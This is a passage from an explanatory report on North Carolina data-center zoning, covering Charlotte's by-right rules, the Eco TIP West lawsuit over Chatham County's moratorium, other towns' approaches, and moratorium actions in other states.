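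### What an existing definition means for new rules

Charlotte was the only community on its staff's June list whose code already defined data centers. The city has less freedom to write new rules because its code also allows data centers by right, and the 2024 down-zoning law protects that permission.

A town that has never allowed data centers has an easier task. It could permit them in one industrial district, require a special permit for each, and refuse them everywhere else. Adding a new use to a district doesn't reduce what anyone may build, so the town wouldn't need the owners' consent. Apex seems to be in this position, since Natelli's statement implies that the town does not yet allow data centers.

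But a code can allow data centers without defining them. Charlotte's staff put Chatham County in the "No" column, yet the county's zoning ordinance allows "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer. County planners applied that category to a proposed data center in October 2025. Owners of this industrial land can make nearly the same down-zoning argument as owners in Charlotte. Durham County already has more than a dozen data centers, so its code must also have allowed them under some heading.

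The hardest cases are zoning codes with no category that clearly fits data centers. If a code forbids every use it doesn't list, the town can probably write whatever data center rules it likes. If planners normally treat an unlisted use like the most similar listed one, an owner could argue that a data center was already allowed as a kind of office or warehouse.

The timing of zoning rules therefore matters a great deal in North Carolina. In January, Central Pines Regional Council advised its members to write their expectations into their zoning codes before proposals arrived. One of its examples was Loudoun County, Virginia, which now requires a special exception for data centers in most industrial districts. A North Carolina town could still start with a rule like that, but it is probably too late for Charlotte to do so in its by-right districts.

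### The lawsuit against Chatham County

Eco TIP West, a land development company, sued Chatham County in state court on April 23, 2026, ten weeks after the county adopted its moratorium. The company owns more than 400 acres of heavy industrial land near Moncure, in an area that state and local officials have promoted to large manufacturers. It planned to build an about 750 MW data center there, partly for cryptocurrency mining, and says it had spent over $11 million on the project.

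Much of the case concerns two days in October 2025. To keep its place in line for power, the company had to give Duke Energy confirmation that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, a few hours before the deadline, the company's lawyer asked the county attorney for a letter. That day the county issued a numbered "Zoning Interpretation" stating that a data center was allowed by right if the site was connected to public water and sewer, and otherwise needed a special use permit. The next day the local utility confirmed that it could serve the site, and the county's planning director wrote that the use was allowed by right.

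This account comes from Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which makes seven claims. Two challenge the whole moratorium, alleging that the county did not follow the law on moratoriums and that the halt amounts to illegal down-zoning. Three would protect only the company's own project, based on vested rights, an exemption from the moratorium, and permit choice. The last two seek damages for an alleged violation of the company's constitutional property rights and attorney's fees.

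The company asked for an exemption at the hearing on February 11 and again in a letter afterward. The county refused and stopped processing the company's site plan, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The county had not filed a formal answer when that article appeared, about a week after the suit. In *Data Center Moratorium*, the county explains that staff and decision-makers needed time to study the effects of data centers and suitable standards before permitting any.

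The county had some reasonable arguments against an exemption. A zoning interpretation explains what the code allows but doesn't approve a particular building. The company had also been spending for at least four years, so it probably spent much of the $11 million before the October letter, and some may have gone toward preparing land that a factory could use just as well. Eco TIP West had already argued that the interpretation counts as a development permit under state law, that nobody appealed it within 30 days, and that the company had also relied on other county and state approvals.

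By mid-September, Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* had reported that a state judge sided with the company. The summary below the headline uses the word "rejected" for the judge's decision on the moratorium, which suggests a broader ruling. The headline is probably more accurate, since a judge does not need to strike down the moratorium for everyone to exempt one project.

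The ruling does not bind a judge in Charlotte, but the reason for it could matter there. If the zoning letter was enough, any owner in Charlotte's by-right districts who obtained a similar letter before June 8 could try the same argument. Charlotte's staff did not list such letters among the exemptions. If the judge relied mainly on the $11 million, few owners without an approved project could match that amount. Charlotte also faces less legal risk from the companies behind its largest projects, because it exempted those projects from the start.

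Legal risk has kept other communities from adopting moratoriums. Forsyth County's proposal failed at the end of September after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Chatham County's leaders still support a halt, and the chair of the county commissioners spoke on October 28 at an event calling for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

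### Salisbury and others that did not pause

Salisbury adopted its June limits on size, noise and water use at the request of a developer planning a site for Flexential, a Colorado firm that already has two data centers in Charlotte. The site would be smaller than the Edged campus elsewhere in Rowan County. Anne Little, the city's community engagement director, told Carolina Public Press that the amendment was a framework for deciding what would be appropriate, not an "open door."

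Salisbury's limits may suit the project better than they suit the neighbors, because the developer asked for them. They could also be hard to tighten. If the amendment allows data centers by right, Salisbury may need owners' consent to withdraw that permission later, as Charlotte does now.

Sanford and Lee County, southwest of Raleigh, also rewrote their rules instead of adopting a moratorium, which they said would create a "legal quagmire." Neighboring Chatham County already had a moratorium.

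Salisbury, Sanford and Lee County have finished new rules without a moratorium, while several communities that adopted one are still writing theirs. Durham and Apex have until spring to finish, and Cary plans to decide on an ordinance by February 2028. The original moratoriums in Brevard, Kings Mountain and Hillsborough have already ended, so each town has had to adopt rules, extend its moratorium or resume accepting applications under its old code. It is too early to judge whether moratoriums lead to better rules than Salisbury's approach of writing them without one.

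Fayetteville's council decided against a moratorium for a different reason. Mayor Mitch Colvin, a consistent supporter of data center investment, pointed out that his county has low wages and is the only urban county in the state's most economically distressed group, Cardinal & Pine reported. Fayetteville has fewer employers competing to move there than Charlotte does, so it has more to lose by turning one away.

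### The national picture

Governments in other states have gone in opposite directions. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reported that the state's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large data centers on June 4, 2026, which would be the country's first statewide moratorium if Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The same day, Hill County, Texas, repealed its two-week-old moratorium because a developer had sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The county adopted a checklist for developers instead and later settled the case by agreeing to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, according to the local television station KXXV. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to another moratorium but left the company free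 to try again. West Virginia has barred local governments from limiting large data center projects, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. North Carolina falls between New York and West Virginia because its cities may stop applications for a time but have limited power over what they must allow afterward.
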